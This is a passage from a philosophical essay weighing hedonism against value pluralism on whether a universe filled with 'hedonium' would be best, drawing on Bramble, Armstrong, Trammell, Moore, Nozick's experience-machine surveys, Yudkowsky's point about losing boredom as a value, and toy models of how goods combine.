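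This is a problem for the machine in *Superintelligence*, which saves resources by letting many minds share most of their hardware. Minds that share too much may turn out to be a single mind, in which case the sharing would also reduce the amount of pleasure.

Bostrom thinks that experiences can even come in fractions. Suppose that chance governs how a computer's parts respond to their inputs, and that on one run they all happen to follow the program. Fully reliable parts would produce the experience and fully random parts would not, and he finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact point in between. A machine with partly reliable parts might produce 0.85 of an experience. It would feel no fainter, but there would be less of it, just as one person's headache is less pain than two people's. A billion tiles at 0.85 each would contain the equivalent of 850 million full experiences,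 so the loss from using cheap, unreliable parts could outweigh the savings.

### Repeated pleasures

A hedonist can accept that the tiles have a billion experiences but deny that these are worth a billion times as much as one. Bramble (2016) argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to how well a person's life goes. A pleasure is purely repeated if it feels no different, as a pleasure, from ones the person has already had.

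His main example is Porky, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman. Porky spends many years in a pigsty enjoying sex with the pigs. He has no friends and knows nothing interesting, but he is never hurt, bored or lonely. Most people think his life is much worse than an ordinary human life, however long he lives, and many philosophers conclude from this that hedonism is false.

Bramble thinks hedonists can agree that Porky is badly off. Bodily pleasures may be less pleasurable than they seem, since they are easy to notice: they come on suddenly and have a definite place in the body. People may underestimate the pleasures of love, learning and art because these build slowly, spread through a person's whole experience and draw attention away from themselves. Porky's pleasures also soon become repetitive. Loving a second friend feels different from loving the first, and enjoying a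 Chopin nocturne feels different from enjoying a Beatles song, but a new pig gives Porky much the same pleasure as the last one.

Bramble's view may seem absurd, because it implies that a woman gets nothing from her morning coffee if it tastes as it did yesterday. Bramble replies that many such pleasures aren't pure repeats, since coffee in a new café, or with old friends and a new topic, can feel subtly different. Pure repeats can also be useful, because they relax people and keep them going until the next new pleasure. A tile of hedonium has no new pleasures ahead, so its repeats aren't useful in this way. If Bramble is right, a tile that feels the same second of bliss over and over for a billion years does no better than a tile that feels it once.

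Bramble's claim about repetition is consistent with hedonism as he understands it. He thinks a hedonist only has to accept that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it affects how their experiences feel, which doesn't require valuing each pleasure in proportion to how pleasurable it is. In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) defends the more traditional measure, at least for happiness, which he distinguishes from well-being. On his account, an enjoyable experience adds to happiness only according to its intensity and duration, so the thousandth cup of coffee adds as much as the first if it is just as enjoyable and lasts as long.

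*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) replies to Bramble with a dilemma. If repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't, Bramble must accept a deeply implausible asymmetry between them. If neither counts, eternal pleasure can be no better for a person than eternal suffering. Once a woman had felt every pleasure and pain she is capable of feeling, her life would go equally well whether she spent the rest of eternity in bliss or in agony. Ruth would also have to say that a tile of dolorium that repeats one second of agony forever is no worse off than one that suffers for a second and stops. I doubt many hedonists would accept this.

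Bramble's claim also depends on his assumption that only the well-being of a whole life matters for its own sake. In *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, Bradley rejects Bramble's later and stronger claim that there is no such thing as being well off at a particular time. If how well off people are at a time matters in itself, the coffee drinker's happy Tuesday can count for something even though it felt exactly like Monday.

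Even if Bramble is right about individual lives, his claim doesn't obviously carry over to a universe. His rule compares a pleasure only with others in the same life, so a girl who swims in the sea for the first time benefits no less because her grandmother felt exactly the same sixty years earlier. By the same reasoning, a thousand tiles that each exist for one second are a thousand lives with one new pleasure each, while a single tile that runs the same second a thousand times has one new pleasure and 999 repeats.

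A civilization that accepted Bramble's rule could therefore avoid the problem by building tiles that last only a moment. Tiles without memory might not even need to be that brief, since little connects one second of their existence to the next and each second may already count as a separate life. It would be strange if wiping a tile's memory made the universe a thousand times better without changing how any moment in it felt.

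To show that a universe of repeats is worth little, a hedonist would also need the principle that a pleasure adds nothing to the world if someone else has already had one just like it. Then the billion tiles would again be worth one unit, and the verdict on hedonium would change completely. But the girl's swim would also add nothing, and Ruth's impartiality makes this very hard for her to accept. Pluralists who value variety in itself have other ways to object to the tiles.

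Bramble's theory has a more direct effect on what goes into each tile. He thinks the most intense pleasures may require real love, because someone who doesn't love you will eventually get small things wrong, by being too impatient, misreading your mood or boring you, and your time together won't feel as it should. So he suspects that even a machine built to produce any experience you like couldn't supply the full pleasures of love over the long run. If he's right, the best tile might have to contain two people and the years they need to get to know each other. But a designer with complete control of a brain could presumably produce the feeling without the other person, and Bramble's argument doesn't show that this is impossible.

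### The smallest happy mind

A tile of hedonium has value to a hedonist only if it feels pleasure. The shortcuts for making hedonium in *Superintelligence* leave out memory, the senses and language. In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) doubts that a system built from descriptions of happy states would always have the happiness its designers intended.

If a programmer gave a program a variable called "joy" and set it to its maximum, nobody would think the program was overjoyed, because "joy" is only a label to remind the programmer what the variable is for. The semantic problem is to explain what makes a symbol inside a machine mean one thing and not another. Armstrong answers that the symbol has to correspond to something in the world around the machine, which may be virtual. He compares Napoleon during a battle with a brain that forms by chance and happens to go through exactly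 the same processes for a day. Napoleon's thoughts correspond to the battle around him, but the other brain's thoughts correspond to nothing, and Armstrong regards it as insane.

A tile without surroundings is more like the chance brain than like Napoleon. For it to feel the joy of seeing a daughter come home, something has to serve as the daughter. Armstrong therefore thinks copying the description of a happy state across the universe might not create any real happiness. A happy tile may have to be more complex than a human mind, because it needs both a mind and surroundings rich enough for that mind to think about.

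The number of copies could matter too. Armstrong considers someone whose identity depends heavily on the idea that she could explore the space around her. In a universe packed with copies of her, there is nowhere left to explore, so the idea is false. A program containing the statement "she could explore" runs the same way whether or not the statement is true, but Armstrong thinks its meaning has changed.

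The obvious reply is that feeling and meaning are different. A dog lying by a stove seems to enjoy the warmth without thinking much about it. If an animal can be as happy as a person, a tile may need far less than a human mind. And if wireheading, which stimulates a brain's pleasure centres, produces real pleasure, then the pleasure doesn't have to be about anything, and a civilization could in principle fill the universe with such brains.

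Armstrong can answer that a brain that never has new experiences and never consults its memories is hardly a human brain any more, but this doesn't show that it feels nothing. His argument is stronger for joy at a reunion than for warmth, and hedonists who disagree about what pleasure is will probably also disagree about how far the argument applies. Tiles still have a minimum size if Bostrom is right that experience depends on large numbers of basic operations and that the work of a single logic gate or memory cell is far too simple to produce it.

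If a tile has to be more complex than its designers hoped, Ruth can accept fewer, larger tiles, even if each has to be a person with a world to live in. Armstrong also points out that simulating people in bad situations could create real suffering. A civilization that made its tiles complex enough to feel real joy would therefore have to worry that some of its failed prototypes might be miserable.

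### When mediocre pleasures are better value

The essay about the monk assumes that the best tile is in a state of peak bliss. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that this could be a mistake even for someone who cares only about total pleasure. (The name "potatium" presumably alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described lives barely worth living as lives of muzak and potatoes.)

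Trammell considers robots that copy themselves, spread from planet to planet and produce pleasure. On each planet, they can use resources to improve the experiences there or to expand. He assumes that the resources needed for an experience are convex in its quality, so each further improvement takes more than the one before. After a certain point, the robots would produce more pleasure by starting new experiences elsewhere than by improving existing ones. They would therefore stop before perfecting the experiences on each planet and produce a mix of mediocre ones.

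A simple example shows how this can happen. Let x be the intensity of an experience, on a scale that goes up to 100, and let its cost be

cost = 1 + 0.01x².

The 1 is the price of having a mind at all, and 0.01x² is the price of making it happy. Dividing by x gives the cost of each unit of pleasure:

cost per unit of pleasure = 1/x + 0.01x.

As x rises, the mind's fixed price is spread over more pleasure, so 1/x falls, but 0.01x rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at x = 10. With 10,100 units of resources, a civilization has these options among others:

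| Intensity of each experience | Cost of each | Number of experiences | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 8,080 | 40,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 5,050 | 50,500 |
| 20 | 5 | 2,020 | 40,400 |
| 100 | 101 | 100 | 10,000 |

The civilization gets five times as much pleasure from 5,050 experiences of intensity 10 as from 100 perfect ones. Perfect bliss gives no more pleasure per unit of resources than experiences of intensity 1, which are barely pleasant.

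The best intensity of pleasure depends on the resources a mind requires. If a mind requires F units instead of 1, pleasure per unit of resources peaks at an intensity of x = 10√F, so milder pleasures are best when minds require less. If designers cut F to 0.01 by stripping out faculties and sharing hardware, the best tile has an intensity of only 1. If Armstrong is right that a happy mind needs rich surroundings, F may be high, and at F = 100 peak bliss is best.

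Trammell makes an exception for robots with limited time. Spreading through space then brings diminishing returns, and it generally makes sense to improve experiences further. The same is true in the example if the civilization has room for only 1,000 experiences. It can then use 10.1 units on each, for an intensity of about 30 and a total of about 30,000. The expansion of space may keep most galaxies out of reach, though Pearce cautions that theoretical cosmology is in flux. If it does, a civilization that had filled the reachable galaxies would have more reason to intensify its existing pleasures.

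The argument depends on the resources needed for pleasure rising fast enough with its intensity, and nobody knows whether they do. If the resources needed were 1 + 0.01x, with no square, pleasure per unit of resources would keep rising up to x = 100. Trammell's assumption does at least have a physical parallel. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015), an analysis of planet-sized computers, finds that slow reversible computing, which wastes little energy as heat, performs more computations per second in total than hotter computing, because the cooler machine can be large enough to more than make up for its lower speed. This shows that running every part as hard as possible can reduce total computation, but it doesn't show that intense pleasure takes more computation than mild pleasure.

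It is also unclear how to measure the amount of pleasure in a slow mind. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether an experience's duration should be measured in clock time or in the time that seems to pass for the person having it. If clock time is the right measure, a civilization could get more pleasure from a mind just by running it more slowly.

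Trammell's argument doesn't refute Ruth's proof, because it changes only the contents of the tile. Hedonium only has to yield the most pleasure per unit of resources, so in the example the tile of intensity 10 is hedonium and the tile of intensity 100 is not. But the argument does weaken Ruth's explanation of why people dislike hedonium. She thought they would feel differently if they could imagine its bliss from within, but if the most efficient tile is only mildly content, people who imagine it accurately will imagine only mild contentment.

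## The pluralist case that pleasure alone is worth little

The oldest well-known version of Daniel's objection comes from the *Philebus*, Plato's dialogue about whether pleasure or thought makes a life good. Socrates asks Protarchus, a young defender of pleasure, whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without memory, judgment and reasoning, he couldn't recall having enjoyed himself, realize that he was enjoying himself now, or work out that he would enjoy himself later. Socrates says this is the life of a mollusc, not of a human being. Protarchus has no answer and no longer wants such a life.

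Socrates runs the same test on a life of complete knowledge with no pleasure or pain, and Protarchus doesn't want that either. Both men prefer a life that mixes pleasure and thought. Socrates said earlier that the good must be sufficient, so that a person who has it needs nothing more. Pleasure isn't sufficient, because adding thought improves a life of pure pleasure. Thought isn't sufficient either, because adding pleasure improves a life of pure thought.

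The reward circuits in Bostrom's scenario have no more memory or judgment than the mollusc. Ruth can reply that a baby enjoys her bath without judging that she enjoys it, so pleasure doesn't depend on judgment. She can add that Protarchus is deciding whether to give up a mind he already has, while the circuits never had one to lose. The mollusc example may therefore show only that Protarchus shouldn't become hedonium, not that hedonium is worth little.

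### Moore's organic unities

G. E. Moore quoted this exchange at length in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and changed the question in a way that answers Ruth's complaint. He asked how good a thing would be if it existed entirely by itself, rather than what anyone would choose to become. He thought it clear that a world containing only the consciousness of pleasure would not be very good, however much of it there was. Near the end of the book, he allowed that intense pleasure by itself may have some slight value.

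Moore used his principle of organic unities to explain how pleasure could matter so much in ordinary life but so little alone. Under this principle, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a beautiful painting in a locked vault is worth 1, and a woman's bare awareness, directed at nothing in particular, is also worth 1. When she sees the painting and recognizes its beauty, the whole may be worth 50. Each part is still worth 1, and the other 48 come from their combination.

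Moore thought that Sidgwick had overlooked this possibility. Sidgwick argued that knowledge and beauty would be worthless without pleasure, and concluded that all their value comes from pleasure. Removing the woman's awareness in the example would also destroy nearly all the value, but that doesn't make her awareness worth 49 on its own. If Moore is right, Daniel can consistently fight for every patient's comfort at the hospice and rate a universe containing only comfort close to 0.

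The principle only makes this combination of views possible. Ruth can accept that wholes can be worth more than their parts and still deny that pleasure gains value when combined with knowledge or love. Pluralists have to support the claim she denies with cases.

### Haydn and the oyster

In a story from Roger Crisp's 1997 book on John Stuart Mill, a soul is waiting in heaven for a life on Earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77. The other life available is an oyster's, which contains only mild bodily pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

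If Haydn's life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, it contains 7,700 in total. An oyster that feels a tenth of a unit a year overtakes him after 77,000 years. A hedonist who adds up pleasure must tell the soul to choose the oyster's life if it lasts longer than that, but most people would choose Haydn's however long the oyster lived.

The soul has no life yet, so unlike Protarchus it isn't giving anything up. On the other hand, people are bad at imagining long stretches of time. Someone who feels no difference between 77,000 years and 77 million probably isn't weighing the oyster's total pleasure, and Ruth can reasonably trust the multiplication over the feeling. The oyster is also only mildly content, which makes it a poor stand-in for intense bliss but a good one for the mediocre, low-resource experiences that Trammell thought might be the most efficient.

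Mill's view lets a hedonist choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, because he thought some pleasures are better in quality than others. *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002) reads him as ranking intellectual pleasures, at least in some passages, above any quantity of bodily ones. On that reading, the oyster's life never becomes better than Haydn's, however long it lasts. Mill's test is that people who know both pleasures wouldn't give up the better one for any amount of the other. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that she feels this way about both reading fiction and eating chocolate, so each would rank above the other. If Mill's ranking survived this objection, hedonium would have to be made of units capable of something like composing, but it would still be hedonium. Crisp himself came to defend hedonism, so he evidently doesn't think the oyster example refutes it.

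### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974 and revised in 1989, offers nearly everything the oyster lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy provide a machine that can give people any experiences they want. They can feel what it is like to write a great poem, bring about world peace, or love someone who loves them. Once inside, they don't remember plugging in. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody needs to stay outside to help. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

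Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any experiences they wanted. Nozick concluded that people care about more than experience. For example, they want to write a poem, not just feel as if they had. Their refusal doesn't strictly prove that anything besides experience is valuable, because people can want things that aren't valuable. The better argument is that many people want contact with reality, and the best explanation is that it is good for them. Since about 2010, philosophers have tested that explanation with surveys.

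In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students Nozick's 1974 choice between the machine and reality. Of the 79 students, 66 chose reality, but often for irrelevant reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine rejected one of the story's assumptions, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned duties to their families. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality also failed to accept the scenario as described, compared with 39 percent of the other people who did.

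In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's offer by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now unplug. He gave each of three versions to a different group of 24 students (summarized in Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). Students in one group learned that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, those in another learned that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and those in the neutral group learned nothing about life outside. Only 3 of the 24 in the prison group wanted to leave, compared with about half of each other group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this 13 percent with the 84 percent who refuse Nozick's offer, without mentioning the prison. A fair comparison has to use the neutral group, where the drop from 84 percent is much smaller.

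The answers about Monaco are the most surprising because about half the students stayed, even though a student who cared about reality or about pleasure had a good reason to go. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. When he added to the neutral version that life outside was nothing like the student's life so far, 59 percent stayed. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still explains the refusals by psychological factors such as this bias and risk aversion.

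Basil Smith argues instead that these people may be sensible. Anyone who leaves a machine loses the people and places they know, and it isn't irrational for a woman to want to keep her husband. Smith also objected that De Brigard's groups were very small. He asked a more varied sample in two countries a similar question, stressing that people who unplugged would have to start their lives over, and 71 percent said they would stay in the machine.

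Weijers tried to remove the bias from Nozick's story in stages. He first tightened the story, then asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris, reasoning that people think more clearly about someone else's life. Finally, he added that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, so neither choice would keep things as they were. In this version, 55 percent wanted Boris to have the machine, compared with the 16 percent who had wanted it for themselves in Nozick's version.

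That is a large shift, but status quo bias may explain only a small part of it. Of the changes, Boris's divided past tests for the bias most directly. It raised support for the machine from 48 percent (45 of 93 students) to 60 percent (75 of 124) in a 2011 trial, but appears to have made almost no difference in the later survey. More of the shift came from tightening the story and from having people choose for Boris. People may think more clearly about strangers, but they may also want comfort for a stranger and something more for themselves.

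In newer surveys, Weijers asked 140 American adults online what would be best for them, and 42 percent said they should accept the machine. In a version given to another 101, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so staying outside meant never seeing them again. In that group, 68 percent said they should accept.

| Situation | People asked | Preferred the machine |
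|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, with a prison cell outside | 24 students | 88% |
| Already inside, with nothing known about life outside | 24 students | about half |
| Already inside, with a fortune in Monaco outside | 24 students | about half |
| Choosing for a stranger who has lived half his life inside | 77 students | 55% |
| A tightened offer to oneself | 140 adults | 42% |
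| The same offer, with family and friends already in machines | 101 adults | 68% |

Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that people care less about reality than about keeping the relationships they have, even if only in experience. A pluralist can accept much of that, since friendship and love are on Daniel's list too. But these people may not value friendship as Daniel does, because many would settle for a simulated friend.

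Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one in the world and the other in a machine. A hedonist must call them equally good for the people who live them. Most readers prefer the real one, and in a survey by Richard Rowland more than 90 percent did, although he did not let them answer that the lives were equal. Even a convinced hedonist has a reason to pick the real life, since it is just as pleasant and may be better if hedonism is false. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the real life does some good in the world, which may lead people to confuse a morally better life with one that is better for the person living it.

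The experience machine is much weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers used to believe. Weijers concludes that, with most of the bias removed, the case gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters to well-being. But this result doesn't fully apply to hedonium. People in the machine still have the experience of writing poems and falling in love, while a tile of hedonium might have no such experiences. Someone who values every kind of rich experience could therefore plug in happily and still think that a universe of identical bliss had lost almost everything of value.

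*Varieties of Hedonism* describes a case closer to hedonium, in which electrodes stimulate a person's pleasure centres as strongly as possible for an ordinary lifespan. Most people think that a life of real accomplishment would be better for that person. A hedonist may suspect that this judgment merely reflects disapproval of self-indulgence, but *Varieties of Hedonism* replies that people practised at setting moral judgments aside still make it. The suspicion is even weaker for hedonium, because a tile has no duties to neglect.

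### Removing one value

Plato, Crisp and Nozick all take several things away at once or replace them with imitations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the goals of artificial minds, argues that removing a single value can ruin a future. His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of humanity's values but doesn't mind doing the same thing over and over. It searches for the best possible experience until further searching isn't worthwhile, then replays the best one it has found until the end of time. If the best experience scores 100 and the next best scores 99, this mind never has a reason to produce the second.

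Losing a value other than boredom could be just as serious. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but didn't care whether it discovered anything, would fill the future with people delighted by breakthroughs they hadn't made. If it instead wanted discoveries but didn't value experience, it might make them all with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this serious, not that every one would.

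He uses "boredom" to mean something more specific than a dislike of repetition. People don't tire of breathing, and they shouldn't tire of thinking, although they do both constantly. But among activities less basic than breathing and more specific than thinking, people want a steady supply that teach them something new. Playing one level of a video game forever would be dull even if the colours changed slightly each time. Similarly, making each hedonium tile's bliss feel slightly different would satisfy a hedonist worried about duplicates, but not someone with this kind of boredom.

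The most common reply is that many kinds of agents would acquire boredom because it is useful. An agent that has to do science, find resources or build spaceships will fail if it gets stuck repeating one action. A gold-mining machine might never get bored of digging, but it would have to get bored of research that led nowhere. Yudkowsky answers that such a machine explores only while it has useful things to learn. As those run out, it shifts its resources from exploring to repeating, whereas a person would still want something new.

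Some critics argue from evolution that boredom will last as long as intelligent beings compete. Parrots, dogs and people get bored, but spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. Long-lived animals seem to need boredom when they must learn to cope with changing surroundings, and competition between intelligent beings keeps their surroundings changing. This may be a good forecast for a galaxy of rivals, but it gives little reason to expect boredom to restrain a power that has no competitors and has finished searching for the best pattern to repeat everywhere.

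Some readers find nothing wrong with a universe in which everyone is living through the best possible moment. Ruth agrees, and she attributes other people's objection to boredom, which is unpleasant and drives people out of ruts. Once nothing better remains to be found, she argues, boredom has no further use, and a mind that can't feel it is no worse off. To disagree, Daniel must hold that novelty is good even when nobody would miss it.

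Losing one value may destroy most of a future's worth if that worth depends on only a few values, but may reduce it only a little if it depends on many. Yudkowsky's vivid examples are meant to show that human values are of the first kind. However, someone who thinks a repeated best moment is worth half as much as a varied future can accept every detail of the examples and still hold that view.

### Sums, caps and products

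A longer list of goods is not enough to condemn hedonium, though pluralists often write as if it were. Suppose Daniel counts four goods (pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement) and a rich world scores 1 on each. Hedonium scores 1,000 on pleasure, because it produces pleasure so much more efficiently, and 0 on the other three. If Daniel adds up the scores, hedonium gets 1,000 and the rich world gets 4.

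If Daniel gives the four goods equal weight and averages them, the rich world scores 1 and hedonium scores 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250, so he prefers hedonium even though he is a pluralist. If pleasure instead has weight w and the other goods share the rest, the rich world still scores 1 and hedonium scores 1,000w, so hedonium scores higher whenever w is above 0.001. A pluralist who gives pleasure only a thousandth of the total weight hardly seems to value it at all, and a denser kind of hedonium would win even at that weight.

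Daniel might instead think that each good matters less the more of it there is. He can put a ceiling on each one by replacing a score of x with

x / (1 + x),

which rises toward 1 but never reaches it. Each of the rich world's scores becomes 0.5, so its average is 0.5. Hedonium's pleasure becomes 0.999 and its other scores stay at 0, for an average of about 0.25. The rich world now wins, but hedonium is worth half as much, which is a long way from worthless.

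The result depends on the number of goods and on how high the rich world scores on each. With twenty goods instead of four, hedonium would be worth about a tenth as much as the rich world. If the rich world scored 250 on each of the four goods, its average would be nearly 1, and hedonium would be worth a quarter as much. The ceiling also has to be low for the rich world to be worth more. If Daniel sets it at a million, by using x / (1 + x/1,000,000), hedonium is again worth about 250 times as much as the rich world, because neither world is close to the ceiling.

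To assign hedonium no value, Daniel has to treat the goods as complementary, so that lacking one removes most of the value of the rest. The simplest way is to multiply them. The rich world then scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while hedonium scores 1,000 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0 and would still score 0 with any amount of additional bliss.

Plain multiplication is still more generous to pleasure than it looks. Suppose the builders of hedonium add a little knowledge, friendship and achievement, enough to score 0.1 on each:

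| How the goods combine | Rich world | Hedonium | Hedonium with a little of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Average with caps | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Product with caps | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.00075 |

If a world's value is simply the product of its goods, a world with a thousand times the rich world's pleasure and a tenth of each of its other goods is worth as much as the rich world. Only a product of capped goods makes it worth far less, about 1 percent as much. Daniel's view of hedonium may therefore need both complementarity and diminishing returns, and having four goods on his list implies neither.

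*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses a toy model to explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. The model gives each of five independent factors a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and multiplies the scores to get the future's value. The average factor scores 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile only about 0.48. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.01 on the fifth is worth 0.01, although its average factor score is about 0.8.

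Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that happiness, autonomy and diversity might combine in this way. If so, a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the best, and so could a future of varied, happy beings engineered to serve. They also imagine a future of blissful "happiness machines". Hedonists and pluralists would disagree about that future just as Ruth and Daniel disagree about hedonium.

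The model shows what follows if goods multiply, but not that they do. As evidence that they do, Moorhouse and MacAskill point to people whose lives go well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. Such lives may be much closer in value to an average life than to the best lives, as we would expect if goods multiply. But depression also stops people from enjoying their friends and finishing their work. If one misfortune lowers all the other scores, the total will fall steeply even if the scores are simply added.

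Hedonists can't object to multiplication itself, because they use it too. Ruth multiplies the resources in a universe by the pleasure each unit yields, so for her a galaxy of unfeeling matter is worth nothing, however large. She and Daniel disagree about which factors to multiply.

### Do goods depend on one another across a universe?

Daniel must also decide what to multiply. Suppose one galaxy contains blissful tiles with no knowledge, and another contains scholars who know everything but feel nothing. If he multiplies totals for the whole universe, the two galaxies could together score very well on pleasure and knowledge, even though nobody in either galaxy has ever enjoyed learning anything. Worse, doubling the number of tiles would double the value of a friendship between two people on Earth who will never hear of the tiles.

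Moore's example avoids this, because the woman is looking at the painting. If she and the painting were in different galaxies, there would be no whole for the extra value to belong to. Daniel would do better to multiply the goods within each life, or within a group of people who share their lives, and then add up the results. Each tile still scores 0, so a town of ordinary people in the middle of a hedonium galaxy keeps all its value, and the tiles around it don't change the total.

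On this version, Daniel adds across lives just as Ruth does, which may commit him to repeating whatever kind of life scores best. Many pluralists also want variety on the list, but a single life can't have variety in the relevant sense. To count the sameness of the tiles against them, he would have to compare lives with one another, and he would again need a reason to care how distant lives are related.

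His case against hedonium also requires him to explain why pleasure in a single life loses its value without other goods, such as friendship. Several of these goods clearly need pleasure. Two people who had never enjoyed each other's company wouldn't have much of a friendship. But it is much less obvious that pleasure needs the other goods. A warm bath on a cold evening seems just as pleasant, and just as good, if the bather learns nothing from it.

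Daniel could answer that pleasure is valuable mainly when someone takes it in something worth enjoying. This would explain why a torturer's enjoyment strikes most people as no good, and why Haydn's delight in a finished symphony seems better than the oyster's contentment. It would also imply that the pleasure of a hedonium tile has little value, since the tile enjoys nothing in particular. Rawlette would say that, in the torturer's case, people are reacting to the harm the torturer does.

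Ruth can explain all the evidence that goods are complementary differently. In human lives, losing one good usually spoils the pleasure of the others. Money is little comfort to a lonely man, and a woman in constant pain can't lose herself in a book. People who have seen this all their lives will expect pleasure without friendship to be hollow, as it usually is among humans. But a tile can't be lonely, so the lack of friendship doesn't spoil its pleasure.

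She can then return to the hospice case. A patient in her last week no longer recognizes anyone, can't follow a conversation and has no plans. She likes having a warm blanket and hearing the piano through the open door. Daniel votes for the blanket and the piano without hesitation. But if the value of a life is just the product of the goods in it, the patient's knowledge and achievement now score about 0, so her pleasure is worth about 0 too.

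Daniel may say that her comfort belongs to a whole life, which included a marriage and forty years of teaching. That doesn't cover a baby who dies after a month, whom he would also want to be comfortable. So he will probably admit, as Moore did, that pleasure has some small value alone. Suppose he gives each unit of pleasure a value of 0.001 on top of the product. Hedonium with 1,000 units then gets 1, against 1.001 for the rich world, but with a billion units it gets a million. However small the value per unit, enough hedonium will outweigh the rich world unless he also caps the total value pleasure can add. But then he has to explain why a patient's comfort should count for less because there is already so much comfort elsewhere.

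Pain makes Daniel's position harder to defend. Dolorium, the painful counterpart of hedonium, also scores 0 on knowledge, friendship and achievement, so simply multiplying the scores makes it worth exactly as much as an empty universe. Daniel can't believe that, so he needs to count pain separately, as bad whether or not anything accompanies it. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise find it more natural to total the goods and the bads separately on views that put a limit on value. Ruth will ask why, in a mind with no memory, friends or thoughts, a second of agony should matter so much if a second of bliss hardly matters.

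Moore thought that intense pain is a great evil by itself, but that intense pleasure by itself is at most a slight good. Many people feel this asymmetry, and Daniel can reasonably give that some weight. But Ruth can explain the feeling without assuming that pain and pleasure differ in value. Everyone has known pain bad enough to drive out every other thought, and very few people have known pleasure like that.

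## Other single-value futures, and whether pluralists would build one too

Ruth uses hedonism in her proof only to decide what to count. If she counted something else and kept her other premises, the same arithmetic would lead her to conclude that the best universe consists of whatever produces the most of that thing. So Daniel's objection to hedonium may have little to do with pleasure. He may dislike any future in which a civilization picks one good and makes as much of it as physics allows.

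### Minds that want what they already have

Some people think a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what she wants. Today, as Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, this view has much the same practical implications as hedonism and pluralism, but a civilization that could design minds could create beings who have everything they want and hardly any pleasant experiences.

A designer who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible can choose which preferences to create. Suppose building a mind takes 1 unit of resources. A mind that longs to see Venice needs another 9 units for the trip, but a mind that longs just as strongly for 7 to be a prime number needs nothing more. With 1,000 units, the designer can satisfy 100 minds of the first kind or 1,000 of the second. The second kind may not feel anything, because a preference can be satisfied without its owner noticing.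 A man who wants his estranged daughter to be well gets what he wants if she is well, even if he never hears from her. The tile could therefore be the smallest machine that counts as wanting something.

Counting only well-informed preferences wouldn't exclude those of the number lovers, since nothing they could learn would disappoint them. Their universe is best under idealized values that give equal weight to all satisfied preferences of the same strength, including those a designer created in order to satisfy them. Someone can care a great deal about preferences and still deny that the created ones count equally. If a doctor gave a healthy man a craving for peppermints and a lifetime's supply of them, it isn't obvious that she would have done him any good.

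Ruth scores this universe at 0 unless the number lovers enjoy themselves, and Daniel scores it about as low as hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might one day engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. This milder version would be harder to recognize as a loss because nobody alive would complain.

### As many lives as possible

The repugnant conclusion is Derek Parfit's name for a consequence of adding up welfare. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living (Parfit, quoted in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). Ten billion lives worth 100 each total 1 trillion, while two trillion lives worth 1 each total 2 trillion, so Ruth must call the second population better.

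Parfit's comparison leaves out the resources each population needs. In the earlier example, an experience of intensity x took 1 + 0.01x² units of resources. If each experience is a separate short life, 10,100 units support 5,050 lives of intensity 10, with a total pleasure of 50,500. A civilization that wanted as many lives worth living as possible would make each life much less pleasant. At an intensity of 0.1 it could have about 10,099 lives, with a total pleasure of only about 1,010. Ruth would score that future at 0.02, so she can accept Parfit's comparison and still reject this use of resources almost as firmly as Daniel rejects hedonium. The future would appeal to someone who thinks that existing is what matters most and that the quality of a life hardly matters as long as it is worth living.

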